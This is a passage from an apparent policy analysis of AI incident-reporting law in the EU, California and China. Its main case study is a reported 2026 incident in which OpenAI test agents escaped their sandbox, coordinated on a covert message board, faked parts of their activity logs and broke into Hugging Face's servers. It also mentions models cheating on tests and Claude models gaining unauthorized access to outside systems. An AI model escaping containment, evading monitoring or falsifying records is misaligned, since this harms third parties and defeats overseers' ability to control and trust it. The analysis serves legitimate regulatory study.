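Article 78 governs almost everything described so far. It applies to information obtained under Article 55, through a provision reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, and the Code applies it to documents that signatories send. The article took effect with the chapter on general-purpose models, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). It has therefore also protected what providers volunteered since August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* gives the full text.

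Paragraph 1 applies to the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which includes outside experts. They must handle information in a way that protects:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets
- the effective application of the Act, including inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
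- classified information

A provider can waive protection for its own trade secrets but not for the other interests, which belong to the public. The paragraph also allows some disclosure. Officials have to protect these interests, but a fact that threatens none of them, such as the number of frameworks received, is not confidential merely because it comes from a provider's filing.

The clause on trade secrets has an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The exception could help a whistleblower or journalist, but it would be a poor basis for regularly sending files to a scientific panel, since most files would not reveal wrongdoing.

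Paragraph 2 repeats that authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, and requires them to secure the data and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. International assessments often look back over several years, so assessors may request a file after the AI Office has closed the case and deleted it. The provider may still have its own copy, but a copy it supplies later is weaker proof of what it told the regulator at the time than the AI Office's copy would be.

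Paragraph 3 mainly protects police, border and asylum authorities. When they use high-risk AI systems, other authorities must consult the country that supplied confidential information before disclosing it in a way that could endanger security. This rule will rarely affect a frontier developer's file, which usually reaches the AI Office directly from the company.

Paragraph 4 is more promising because it states that the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. If three providers reported that their agents had deleted logs to avoid monitoring, the AI Office could warn publicly that agents from several providers had done this, and anyone could cite the warning. But the paragraph only preserves powers that authorities have under other rules. Even a vague warning could also identify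 a company, because few providers may have systemic-risk duties. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 would.

### Sharing with foreign regulators

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU). They may do so where necessary, in line with international and trade agreements, and only with authorities that have a confidentiality arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection.

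A lawyer could reasonably argue from the paragraph's purpose that it should include the UN Panel. Systemic risks cross borders, and Virkkunen has said that incidents like the Hugging Face breach are often international and likely to recur. The paragraph allows multilateral arrangements as well as bilateral ones, so its drafters expected information to circulate within groups. If the Panel accepted the same secrecy duties as a foreign regulator, the provider would be no worse off. The 193 governments of the UN General Assembly established the Panel, and most of them are third countries.

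The wording suggests the opposite and will probably prevail. The Panel is neither a regulator nor an authority of any country. EU lawmakers also know how to include international bodies, as they did in the EU's data protection law, which has a chapter on transfers to "third countries or international organisations". Paragraph 5 closely follows a clause in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices that lets regulators of the same products exchange findings. A court would hesitate to extend an exception to a duty of secrecy beyond its text, particularly for a body that has no published rules on storing confidential material.

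The International AI Safety Report has an even weaker claim, because it is a publication written by experts, not an institution that could sign an arrangement. Britain's AI Security Institute could sign one, but neither it nor CAISI in the United States has the power to regulate developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China is a regulatory authority. The wording of paragraph 5 would therefore cover China's regulator more easily than the scientific institutes of two of the EU's closest partners, although the EU would still need to be satisfied that the files would remain confidential.

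New York's DIGIT, which has regulatory powers, may be the best American candidate for an arrangement with the AI Office, although a lawyer would have to decide whether a state authority counts as an authority of a third country. The arrangement would mostly help the two regulators compare what the same company told each of them. If it also allowed them to publish joint findings, assessors could cite those.

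It is unclear whether the Commission has made any arrangement under paragraph 5 for AI. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that the AI Office would receive unique information from providers and "should engage much more actively in international fora", while respecting trade secrets. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels is now pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Agreeing on global rules could take years, but a confidentiality arrangement between two regulators is a much smaller task, and the AI Act already provides for it.

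### Requests from the public

The EU's law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, gives every EU citizen and resident a right to request documents from the Commission without giving a reason. A Panel member who lives in the EU could therefore apply. The law covers documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies, so it does not cover a technical file that the AI Office has never requested.

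Several exceptions to public access would apply to the files the AI Office does have. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, so many details of cyber capabilities would be protected. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. It normally consults the company that wrote the document before deciding.

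An assessor would argue that governments have an overriding interest in understanding dangerous AI models. EU courts usually expect a more specific interest than transparency in general, and they may ask why the applicant needs the particular document to serve it. A document disclosed under this law becomes available to everyone, so the Commission could not use the law to send the UN Panel a full copy and refuse the same copy to a competitor.

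The EU's Court of Justice has handled access to regulators' files in two ways that could apply to AI files. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), it allowed the Commission to presume, without examining each document, that opening the file of a cartel case would harm the companies and the investigation. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), it refused to apply such a presumption to reports on drug trials. A company that wanted to keep passages secret had to explain specifically how releasing them would harm it.

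A model report is much like a drug trial report, because a company submits it before marketing a product and uses it to show that the risks are acceptable. A reply to the October requests looks more like part of a cartel file. If the courts accept this distinction, assessors would have a fair chance of getting redacted model reports but little chance of seeing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic while an investigation is open. The Commission would respond that Article 78 gives AI files stronger protection than drug trial reports. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so the courts have had almost no time to consider the question.

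Energy figures might be easier to obtain than the rest. EU rules based on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information, require institutions to interpret most exceptions to disclosure narrowly when a request concerns the environment, as a request for a model's electricity consumption arguably does. However, the strongest part of those rules concerns emissions, and electricity consumption is not itself an emission. The applicant would also have to wait until the AI Office had obtained the figures for its own purposes.

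Requests for documents that the AI Office wrote itself are the most likely to succeed. According to Uuk, the office presented a review of technological developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026. The review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which are much the same subjects as those of an international assessment. A researcher could request the slides, the blank questionnaires from August and the number of incident reports received. The Commission might redact some of this, but they contain fewer trade secrets than a provider's file, and the review may already combine information from several companies.

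Officials cannot bypass these procedures by sharing a file informally. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union binds them to professional secrecy, especially about companies and their business relations. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006), an EU court held that this duty covers only information that few people know, whose disclosure could cause serious harm, and which someone has a legitimate interest in protecting. An unpublished test result that shows a dangerous capability would usually meet all three conditions, but it would no longer meet the first once the provider published it in a system card.

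### The EU's own scientific panel

Under the AI Act, only scientists who advise the EU have an official route to see providers' files. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report.

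The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). For each task, the Commission may appoint a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. If the rapporteur needs a provider's documents, at least a third of the panel (20 members when it is full) must authorize a request. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the documents and that the request is no broader than necessary. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks of the request being complete. If it agrees, the Commission requests the documents from the provider.

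Only the rapporteur and contributors may read the information provided, for a limited time and through a secure channel. The rapporteur must first sign a declaration promising to use it only for the stated purpose. All panel members also sign a general declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it.

The promise about purpose is stricter than a duty of secrecy. If Bengio were the rapporteur on a task about hidden misbehavior in AI agents and read several companies' model reports, a duty of secrecy would stop him from describing them to the UN Panel. The declaration would also stop him from using them there without mentioning them, for example by asking the Panel to look more closely at a risk he knew about only from the files. He could raise the same risk if public evidence also pointed to it, but it would be hard for anyone, including him, to tell how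 much of his concern came from the files.

A request is justified only if the documents are necessary for one of the panel's tasks under the Act. These tasks include developing methods to evaluate models and advising on which models pose systemic risk, but not writing a general survey of AI capabilities. Still, the panel could base an opinion partly on confidential documents, and some opinions would interest assessors everywhere, such as one on how to test whether a model hides its reasoning.

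Assessors could cite such an opinion, because the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, unless the text would disclose business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. Readers could not check the confidential evidence behind a published opinion, but they would know the panel members' names and could read their declarations of interest and the panel's rules of procedure. They would therefore have more reason to trust the opinion than an anonymous official's summary.

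Hearings would be easier to check because the secretariat must publish the list of participants and the conclusions. If three members ask for a hearing, the chair may have the secretariat organize one with companies and other stakeholders to gather evidence. A company's representative might decline to answer, but every government can read the published conclusions.

The European Commission reports that the panel discussed loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and recursive self-improvement at a special meeting on 9 October 2026. These subjects matter to international assessments, but the rules do not require the secretariat to publish conclusions because a special meeting is not a hearing. If the panel turned the discussion into a formal opinion, the UN Panel could cite the opinion in its first comprehensive report in 2027.

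### Decisions and consent

A formal case could eventually make some confidential evidence public. The Commission usually publishes its competition decisions after removing business secrets, and would probably do the same with a major decision under the AI Act. Such a decision would be unusually good evidence because it would set out facts that investigators had tested and the company had been able to contest. An appeal would also lead to a public judgment.

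A decision might come too late for the UN Panel's current members. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2025, nearly two years after opening the case against X. On that schedule, a decision about OpenAI or Anthropic would arrive in late 2028, a few months before the Panel members' three-year terms end. The company could also offer commitments to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepted them and closed the case, it would have less reason to establish in detail what had gone wrong.

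Getting the documents with the provider's consent is much quicker. As in California, the confidentiality rules do not stop a provider from sharing its own documents. It could send the UN Panel its model report with the trade secrets removed, or publish the forecasts from its framework. A company under investigation would probably take legal advice before releasing anything about the incidents.

Providers would still choose what to share, but the AI Office could make the selection less arbitrary without disclosing anything confidential. It could ask all providers of models with systemic risk for permission to pass on the same named sections of their model reports. If even half agreed, assessors could compare those companies on the same sections, which they cannot do with system cards.

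## The Hugging Face intrusion and the limits of mandatory reporting

The rules on who may read an incident report matter only when a developer has to file one. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. California officials concluded that state law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. OpenAI reported it to the EU, though lawyers there disagree about whether it had to.

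### What the public learned, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It ran them in an isolated environment with their usual safeguards reduced. Without being told to, the models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke into its servers to look for them.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, in more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A week later, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

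Important details emerged only in August. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, describes a talk that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference on 5 August. They said that many copies of the model had shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. According to Küsters' account of the talk, only an outage revealed this activity, about two months after it began.

Three weeks after the talk, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) revealed that an internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not understand what this meant. They restarted the tests after making repairs that happened to wipe the message board. The agents soon rebuilt it, and the break-in followed within days.

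Outside investigators published their findings on the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which was based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

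OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they covered as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the first warning signs appeared.

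The public record is now unusually detailed, with a 37-page technical report from OpenAI and a 91-page outside analysis. An assessor can cite both, and neither company published anything because an AI law required it. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed the questions that outsiders needed answered, such as how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. By the end of August, the company had answered many of them. But OpenAI's own account is still the main source on whether its precautions and response were adequate.

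### California's definition of a critical safety incident

Under the definition that California shares with New York and Illinois, an event is a critical safety incident if it falls into one of four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
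3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

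The first three categories require actual harm. The intrusion injured nobody, and no published account puts the damage near $1 billion. It therefore qualifies only if it meets every part of the fourth category.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the first part, deception, was met, because no public account showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet breaks a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. The faked logs make the case for deception much stronger, since developers keep logs to see what their agents have done. OpenAI could still dispute whom the agents meant to mislead. Some of them believed that the test's grading program would check how they had found an answer. If they faked the logs only to pass that check, it is less clear that they were deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring.

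The next part concerns the evaluation. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of an assigned target. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the event arguably satisfies this part, and a later disclosure supports them. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first message on 12 May during a training run, not an evaluation.

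Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest part to show. Arnold and Llerena argue that an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is much less severe than an event that kills dozens of people. But the law requires increased risk here, not harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are mentioned in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible.

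The company also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about internal tests that run without those instructions and software. The law also does not specify a baseline for judging whether the risk has "materially increased".

California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. This is true, but it leaves unclear which part of the fourth category the event did not meet. Snow spoke 16 days before the outside investigators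 published their findings, and the office is not known to have reconsidered since.

Some confusion about the law may have contributed. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the fourth category, the only one that could have applied.

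The 15-day reporting deadline creates another difficulty. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, more than three weeks before the finding about the logs became public. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need a full investigation to know whether an event meets the definition, even though reports are meant to produce that information. Under the present wording, a company that investigates slowly or superficially may never learn that it had a duty to report. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the hack, which could test the office's reading of the law.

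Other bodies that count AI incidents use a lower threshold. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that has an entry dated 21 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The entry classifies the event as an incident because a malfunctioning AI system led directly to a cyberattack. But software wrote the entry, which states that the agents stole no customer data, even though Hugging Face had said five days earlier that it was still checking. The monitor can help an assessor find events below California's threshold, but the assessor would need better evidence to establish what happened.

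### The EU's definition and OpenAI's report

In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of Article 55 as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

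- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody died in the Hugging Face intrusion, and a platform for sharing AI models is not an obvious example of critical infrastructure. A breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights is possible, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and OpenAI says its agents obtained limited private data. But someone would have to show that a specific obligation was breached. Hugging Face also had to rebuild compromised machines and replace stolen credentials, but no court is known to have decided whether this counts as serious harm to property. DLA Piper observes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague.

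The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a better reason to report. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches implies that its drafters expected such reports.

OpenAI did file a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) also states that the company disclosed the events to the AI Office. The Commission has not published the report.

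Other accounts are less clear about which incident OpenAI reported. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that an incident report had arrived, but the article was about a different event, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, assumed that the report was about the website. Euractiv's later article states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack but not the website takeover. This account is more convincing because Euractiv also obtained the Commission's confirmation about a third event.

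That event involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted it in May and tried to exploit a flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission's spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the event and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

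The AI Office received a formal report on one of these three events. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The evidence is consistent with this, since the Hugging Face intrusion was the worst of OpenAI's known incidents. An assessor who knew only the number of reports would underestimate how often agents had escaped.

Hennis was probably wrong about the subject of the report, but his explanation of why a company might file a report it is not required to file applies equally to Hugging Face. Under the Code, reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it safer for a company to report an ambiguous event. A company that publicly supports wider disclosure would also look inconsistent if it used a technicality to avoid filing.

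Hennis also points out that the Code covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and certain ones require them to reassess their framework or update a model report. They therefore need a way to track near misses, even when they do not have to report them. An assessor could ask a developer for its list of near misses, which would probably be more informative than its serious incident reports.

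### Whether the AI Act covers models under test

Even clear, serious harm might not be reportable if it happened during a test. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the main model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers also think the exemption places such testing outside the Act.

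The best reply is that the exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models was already on the market. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI says the unreleased model drove the main break-in, but that Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

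The Act's preamble exempts some models that companies use purely for internal processes, but states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read literally, this includes an unreleased model. However, a preamble can only help to interpret an article, not override it, and Article 2(8) is fairly clear.

Another argument, that the exemption does not apply because the agents reached the real world, is weak. The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its models inside.

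Herbosch concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Whether an incident is reportable could depend on which models the developer happens to be testing. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model that week, the same break-in would have had a much weaker connection to the Act. Such cases will recur because, as Küsters notes, developers run their most demanding tests before release. He proposes that the Commission clarify how providers should report serious incidents from these tests, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. He also points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations.

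The Commission is acting as if the Act applies. According to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report, the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Either company could challenge the Commission's authority in court. If it won by invoking the research exemption, the AI Office would lose its main legal basis for collecting records about unreleased models that escape from tests.

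### Models and developers outside the laws

Neither California nor the EU requires incident reports about every AI model. Both use the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of danger, but California's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's 10^25. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider may contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

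If a developer publishes the relevant figures, a standard way to estimate the computation used to train a model is to multiply its number of active parameters by the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

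| Model | Operations in training | Incident reports in California? | Incident reports in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Unpublished, presumably above 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's unreleased research model | Unpublished, similar scale to Sol | Yes | Disputed |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes, from August 2027 at the latest |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss AI Initiative) | About 6 × 10^24 | No | No, unless designated |
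| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | About 3 × 10^24 | No | No, unless designated |

"Yes" in the table means the developer must report an event if it meets the definition. The answers for New York and Illinois will probably match California's once their laws take effect.

Thresholds based on computation will become less useful as training becomes more efficient. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open models, will soon match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Some of them may be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and California would then receive no mandatory reports about them.

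Frontier developers must report incidents to California even if their revenue is below the state's $500 million threshold. The background paper for the August hearing combines this threshold with the computing threshold, which wrongly suggests that smaller frontier developers have no duties. But the revenue threshold does apply to summaries of the risks from using models internally, so a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train a model above 10^26 operations and never have to send California such a summary.

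Several exemptions also depend on what a model is for or how its developer releases it:

- **Research.** Besides exempting tests before release, the AI Act exempts models that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research. California has no equivalent general exemption.
- **Open models.** The EU's exemption for open-source models does not extend to those with systemic risk, so their providers must report serious incidents. California treats open and closed models alike.
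- **Government and military use.** The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. California excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

The military exemption matters less to the UN Panel than to other assessors, because its mandate excludes military AI anyway.

With open models, practical obstacles limit reporting more than legal exemptions do. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, because the safeguards of commercial models blocked its requests. It ran the model on its own machines so that no sensitive data would leave the company. If the model had misbehaved there, its developer would have had no way of knowing. California's duty to report applies to the developer, so nobody would have had to report the misbehavior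 to the state.

The last gap in mandatory reporting is geographic. The AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. California can enforce its law only against companies under its courts' jurisdiction. A developer that serves only its home market in Asia may fall outside both laws. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The three US states have since followed, but developers in most other countries have no known duty to tell their own governments when an agent escapes.

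### Reasons to keep the duties narrow

The most common objection to wider duties is cost. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, expects wider duties to raise costs for smaller developers and create a regulatory "moat" around established ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it told California's governor that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs.

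This is a stronger objection to mandatory monitoring than to mandatory reporting. Monitoring models throughout training takes computing power and engineers, and OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused significant cost and delay. Filling in four items on a form takes an afternoon, so cost alone is a poor reason to restrict who must report.

Over-reporting is a more serious concern. Before the intrusion, METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every such attempt, Cal OES would receive so many trivial reports that it might overlook an important one. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face intrusion involved hundreds of agents and thousands of actions over several days, so a badly drafted rule could produce one report or 700.

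A wider duty might also discourage testing. A company that must tell the state about every alarming result can reduce what it has to report by running fewer or easier tests. The exclusion in California's fourth category reduces this problem, because a developer can try to provoke deception without having to report it if the model deceives. Arnold and Llerena, who favor wider duties, acknowledge the danger. They would require a minimum standard of risk assessment, so that companies could not escape reporting by testing less, and would let companies anonymize and combine some reports.

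### Proposals to widen the duties

Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers must report only events that cause deaths or enormous damage, governments will mostly learn what they would have known anyway. They want developers to report the theft of a model or loss of control even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they would require a report when an event could change the government's understanding of a risk because it was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, or exposed a safety or security failure. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet all three criteria.

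To limit over-reporting, they would require a short report for a wide range of events and a detailed one only for the worst. Regulators could revise the list of reportable events by rule, dropping a type of event once they understood it well. Developers could report less urgent events periodically, which would leave their engineers free to deal with an incident while it was happening. The design is sensible, but it needs an agency with the staff and authority to keep revising the list, and California has not given Cal OES that rulemaking power for incidents.

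State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. He is probably right. SB 1047 would have required reports when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or when a developer's controls failed critically, even if the model deceived no one. But the event had to increase the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about catastrophic risk.

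Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI followed on 21 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked for two changes:

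- Developers should have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.
- They should have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models cannot get around internal controls.

The monitoring proposal is valuable because SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own past tests and found three cases, which it might otherwise never have noticed, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not been running that system on the tests involved.

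OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It probably would not cover the German website, which the agents reportedly took over to exchange messages rather than to obtain confidential information. It also would not cover the message board inside OpenAI's systems, because no third party was involved. The board was the earliest warning, and if a state office had heard about it in June, it could have asked questions before the attack. A better definition would include any case in which agents evade a developer's restrictions and communicate without permission, even if they never leave the company's network.

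Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. The Next Web cites a *Business Insider* writer who argued that the company could advertise how well its unreleased models hack and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, welcomed the proposal. Calvin said that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helps.

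The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no such amendment is known to have passed. In November, the state was still recommending that lawmakers widen incident reporting, among other changes.

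## China's algorithm registry and security assessments

China's rules apply to many AI models that fall below the computing thresholds in California and the EU. They cover services based on whether the public can use them, so a company may have to make a filing for a chatbot built on quite a small model. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, now has files on more than 1,200 generative AI services. It publishes the services' names, but very little of what the companies wrote about them.

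### Two filings for one chatbot

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs two filing systems, and a typical chatbot goes through both. The older one, the algorithm filing, began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The CAC wrote these rules for systems that rank posts, suggest videos or dispatch delivery drivers. A company files within ten working days of offering the service, so the filing describes a service that is already running.

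The newer system covers generative AI. The 2023 interim measures require providers to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing. In practice, the CAC has added a separate generative AI filing that the measures do not mention. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers and describes the algorithm filing as largely a formality and the generative AI filing as much harder, with repeated testing by the authorities before launch. Lawyers at Fangda Partners still described a "dual filing" requirement in 2026 (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*).

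Both systems apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators extend this phrase beyond social media to ordinary chatbots and image generators, and sometimes to products meant for businesses. The 2023 measures do not apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so an unreleased model stays out of the registry, however capable it is.

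A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China first files its algorithm online with the central CAC. According to Sabio's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, the company provides information about its business and the staff responsible, then describes the product's algorithm, security controls, monitoring and emergency procedures. It also uploads a security self-assessment.

The generative AI filing goes to the provincial branch of the CAC. Bit Wise lists five attachments:

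- a security self-assessment report
- the service agreement for users
- the rules for labeling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- the set of questions the company used to test the model

The company also creates accounts so that officials can test the chatbot themselves. If they dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, possibly several times. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hires outside agencies for these tests, but they did not know which ones. Sources disagree on whether provincial officials run their own tests or just forward the documents to Beijing.

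Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, describes companies as merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators in effect issue licenses, because they withhold acceptance until satisfied with a model's safety. The evidence on repeated testing supports Sheehan. The testing also matters to assessors because Chinese officials may have results from before a model's release, whereas Cal OES has no power to run such tests itself.

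A company that just calls another company's filed model only has to register its application with the local CAC. Either way, a live application must show its users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

### The tests in the national standard

The interim measures do not explain how to assess a generative AI service. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, provided the details in a technical document in February 2024. A national standard that builds on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

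The 2024 document requires a company to assess its training data, model and safeguards, either itself or through an outside evaluator. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical advice. It also sets minimum sample sizes and pass marks.

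| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
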